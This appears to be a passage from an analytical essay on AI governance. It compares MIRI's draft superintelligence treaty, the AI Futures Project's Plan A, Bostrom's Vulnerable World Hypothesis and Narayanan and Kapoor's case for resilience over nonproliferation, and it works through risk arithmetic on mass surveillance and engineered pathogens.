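The most serious new risk is abuse of power. The council could amend the treaty without other members' consent, so the United States and China could rewrite the rules for everyone. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities it believed were developing superintelligence, and the others would promise not to retaliate. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Intelligence services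 could make a similar mistake about a data centre that looks like an ordinary warehouse.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, with very little to stop them from keeping power permanently. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but a weaker one for putting two governments in charge. If the halt ended while a government still controlled the chips, that government could also misuse superintelligence.

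In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends a milder alternative, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, against similar fears. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Chip factories, big chip buyers and data centres would have to register and admit inspectors. Alexander compares this to the rules for drugs such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without creating a police state.

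Alexander's comparison is fair for chip factories and large data centres, but MIRI's draft goes further than drug regulators, who don't track where pharmacologists work or stop them from teaching better chemistry. Plan A takes the opposite approach to research, requiring companies to publish their methods so that no company or country gets far ahead. Plan A is therefore less intrusive for researchers, but it depends more on controlling chips because everyone would learn how to use them more efficiently.

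### Acting early or late

Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt would be less intrusive now than later. Most AI chips are still in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few companies make nearly all new chips. Each year of delay puts more chips in more places and gives governments more time to build secret sites. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must also control how people use it, which means checking what they ask it to do. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* warns that "all bets are off" if the agreement begins after AI has started to improve itself rapidly.

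The argument is sound as far as monitoring goes, but governments that acted early would be restricting research and moving private property before anyone had shown that superintelligence was close or that it would be lethal. If the danger turned out to be small, they would have given up a great deal for nothing, and the officials who ran the system would have an interest in keeping it.

The draft treaty was already somewhat late by the end of 2026. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so they concentrated on training. Since then, AI models have found weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used encryption, and the same kind of ability is useful for AI research. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo needs only eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep twice that many without monitoring.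 Governments that signed the treaty now would have to decide whether to leave such servers alone or start inspecting what people run on them.

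## If anyone could build a bomb: Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

To inspect what people run on ordinary servers, governments would have to watch a great many server owners, nearly all of them harmless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that some technologies could justify watching everyone. Bostrom wasn't writing mainly about AI and didn't claim that such a technology already exists.

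### A bomb made of glass and metal

Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion without fissile material, by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

If there had been an easy way to build a bomb, Szilárd, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept it secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If Washington had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. The government would then have had to restrict the materials. It could have banned glass production and seized batteries, but old window panes would still have been everywhere. In his pessimistic scenario, Bostrom expects law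 and order to collapse. Even in his optimistic one, he expects paid informers, frequent police raids on homes and perhaps executions on the spot.

Real nuclear weapons are closer to being something anyone could build than they seem. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. He also quotes the American bomb designer Ted Taylor, who believed that someone who had the plutonium could build a crude bomb with little else that was hard to get.

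### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

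He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes:** individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction.
- **Safe first strike:** powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- **Worse global warming:** a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating.
- **Surprising strangelets:** a new technology causes a disaster that nobody foresaw, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

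Watching citizens mainly helps against bombs that individuals could easily build. It does little about a race between governments, which is the problem MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence is meant to solve.

A technology could destroy civilization even if it were harder to make than a bomb of glass and metal. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks civilization might survive, because most cities would escape. If a group like that could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

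Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police people before they act, or govern the whole world more effectively. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a disaster, though he favours slowing especially dangerous research. Changing motives helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one attacker or 100,000. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation in only about 6 per cent of cases. That leaves policing and global governance, and for easy nukes he thinks the policing would have to be close to perfect.

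### Ten thousand people or a million

The argument depends on numbers that Bostrom mostly leaves out. Suppose N people each have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently does so in a given year with probability p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives the results when p is one in a million.

| People with the means | Chance within a year | Chance within ten years |
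|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

The people in the bottom row are no more dangerous individually than those in the top row. There are just more of them.

The physician John Sotos (2017) uses the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He thinks that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with nuclear weapons. To estimate roughly how many might one day be able to do it with biotechnology, he searched papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 180,000 names that appeared on five or more. If all of these people had the means and p were one in a million, the chance of catastrophe would be about 16 per cent a year, and the cumulative chance would pass 50 per cent within four years. If p were one in a billion, reaching 50 per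 cent would take almost 3,900 years. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and nobody knows p to within a factor of a thousand. The formula is therefore good evidence that risk grows as a capability spreads, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of how large the risk is.

It also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred does, a million people pose the same risk as ten thousand in the table. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. An AI model that gave good technical advice could increase the risk by giving more people the means to attack and by helping more of them succeed.

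The formula also leaves out defences. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts has the same effect as a 99 per cent failure rate. To bring the yearly risk from a million people down to 0.1 per cent, a defence would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If ten times as many people had the means, it would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 to keep the risk at that level.

The assumption of independence is more complicated. Differences between people hardly affect the result. If a tenth of the million people each have a probability of one in 100,000 and the rest would never do it, the yearly risk is still 63 per cent. Causes that affect everyone matter much more. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the weapon doesn't work for anybody, and a 10 per cent chance that it works and everyone's probability is one in 100,000. The average probability is still one in a million, but the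 yearly risk falls to 10 per cent. On the other hand, one successful attack could inspire others, as Bostrom expects would happen with easy nukes.

The same formula applies to people who mean well. Bostrom observes that if enough people can each decide to publish something dangerous, somebody probably will, even if most of them think it unwise. Suppose ten AI developers each build a model that would help people make pathogens, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the model's weights are safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent.

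### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", whose parts have deliberately Orwellian names, to show what nearly perfect policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing with their hands and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse.

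Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person a year could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global output. For today's population that would be about $1.15 trillion a year, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces. He doesn't predict that the system would cost $140 per person, but the figure no longer looks far-fetched. Patel's estimate for having AI watch America's security cameras works out at about $300 per camera a year, and he expects that price to fall fast. Continuous video and sound from several cameras would cost far more, and the tags, networks and staff would add to the cost.

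Accuracy would be a harder problem than money. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag about 820,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for every plotter, and still miss about 80 plotters. With easy nukes, those 80 could destroy 80 cities, and a single plotter with a sufficiently lethal pathogen could do as much damage. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been lost, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

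### Who watches the watchers

Bostrom calls the need for protection a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't try to assess the other reasons it must be weighed against, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should build such a system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people timid and conventional, and that a bad world government might prevent anyone from replacing it. According to Futurism, he told a TED audience that mass surveillance carried "massive risks". In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

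Critics sometimes ignore these reservations. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained in the comments that it treated the panopticon as Bostrom's plan. The essay's author admitted some sloppy wording but still thought Bostrom was wrong on the narrower claim.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a fairer complaint in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because they are already well known, and Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new reasons to want more government should look just as hard for new dangers in it. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, since he has never seen data showing it. This is a good reason not to treat the hypothesis as established, but past data can't show much about a weapon nobody has invented yet.

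One danger is that a government could build the system for emergencies and then use it for something else. Bostrom argues that the system would have to exist in advance, because someone might publish a recipe for mass destruction only days or hours before the first attack. A government could keep it on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He hopes that technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use, would make abuse harder. But a president who had taken control of the police and the courts could probably also replace those parties.

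The formula for attackers also applies to governments. If 193 countries each ran such a system, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of falling to a ruler who abused it, the chance that at least one would fall within a year would be about 62 per cent. The people living there might then have no way to remove him. A single world system would have fewer chances to go wrong, but nobody could escape it or help from outside. Abuse of either kind of system could last much longer than an ordinary dictatorship, so total surveillance is itself a catastrophic risk. Anyone proposing it should at least make a rough comparison between that risk and the one it prevents.

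The panopticon would also leave some of the largest dangers in place. Governments built the nuclear arsenals and the biggest biological weapons programmes, and they would also run the surveillance. Accidents at authorized laboratories might look like normal work. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 almost certainly came from laboratory stocks, a precedent Sotos also cites.

### When the argument applies to AI

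Bostrom argues that once a dangerous ability spreads to millions of people, controls have to cover everyone who might have it, including people who would never misuse it. The claim that AI will force security controls further into civilian life than nuclear weapons did is a special case of this argument.

This holds only if two things are true. First, no bottleneck can remain, in AI or at any other step toward causing harm. Even if everyone on Earth could learn from an AI model how to build a nuclear bomb, N would still be small because hardly anyone has plutonium. Second, attack must be easier than defence. If a million people can find a flaw in a program but its maker can repair every copy overnight, most of them will find nothing left to attack.

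Nielsen adds that vulnerability depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of nature. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on which antibodies people already have. His "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view: technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without much stronger government. He believed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts. A society can also make its world friendlier by developing protective technology before dangerous technology, an idea Bostrom shares.

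### Resilience instead of control

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against controlling access to AI. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and exclude military AI from their analysis. They want governments to reject nonproliferation, by which they mean export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Instead, they want governments to invest in resilience, so that society is harder to harm and recovers faster.

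Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is partly practical. The knowledge needed to train models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so restrictions would need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep working. Bostrom would agree that blocking the spread of a cheap capability leads to ever more intrusive government, but he thinks people may have to accept this to survive, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to choose another policy.

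They also argue that nonproliferation makes society fragile. If a few companies supply everyone's AI, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product built on that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If weights leak or someone finds a cheaper way to train, a country that relied on keeping models scarce will have few other defences. Misuse is also often impossible to detect from the request a model receives. A marketer and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model that refuses to write it.

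They object on grounds of liberty that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This objection is strong against rules that make sense only if superintelligence is near, but weaker against Bostrom's narrow case. Almost everyone agrees that nobody should release a plague, though reasonable people can still reject the cameras used to enforce that rule.

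In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson praised Kapoor and Narayanan's essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, but asked what would happen if it was wrong. He thought AI's unpredictable abilities could justify "extraordinary" rules that keep companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They argued that governments would restrict frontier models first, then open-weight models, then research and the movement of researchers. They challenged supporters of extraordinary rules to say where the restrictions would stop.

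China's shortage of chips shows that they go too far when they say AI has no physical bottleneck. But open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so restrictions mostly gain time, which they want governments to use for defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. They admit that this took time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. The wave of critical flaws in October 2026 and the breaches of South Korean banks suggest that attackers can move faster than many organizations can make repairs. Defenders can still win if somebody pays for the work, but governments are bad at this. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that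 resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's belief that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and their willingness to give speculative risks a low priority. Slow adoption by businesses offers little reassurance here anyway because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new model.

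### Can society absorb an engineered plague?

Resilience is least convincing as a defence against engineered pathogens. Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defence will keep up. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders may need a different remedy for each. Defenders must also detect the outbreak, identify the cause, develop and test a treatment, make perhaps billions of doses and persuade people to take them, all before the disease has spread too far. A weapon that disrupts essential industries might not have to be very lethal. The first covid vaccines were developed in record time, but they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, by which time the disease had killed more than a million people.

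Some defences work even when the pathogen is unknown. Better air filtration, which Bostrom recommends, and good masks would slow many airborne diseases, including new ones. But they would have to be in place in many buildings before an attack, and few governments have paid for that.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on stopping attackers before they have a weapon. They point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. This is sensible, but it is also nonproliferation, applied to biology instead of AI. It is compatible with Bostrom's milder proposals, because both would control a step that few attackers can skip.

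Screening DNA orders affects the companies that make DNA and the laboratories that buy it, a far smaller group than everyone with a computer. But laboratories may come to own machines that make DNA, which would leave no orders to screen. Bostrom would prevent this by having a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting customers buy the machines. Researchers would lose some convenience and privacy. Governments would have to act before many laboratories owned the machines, because taking them back would require searching for them.
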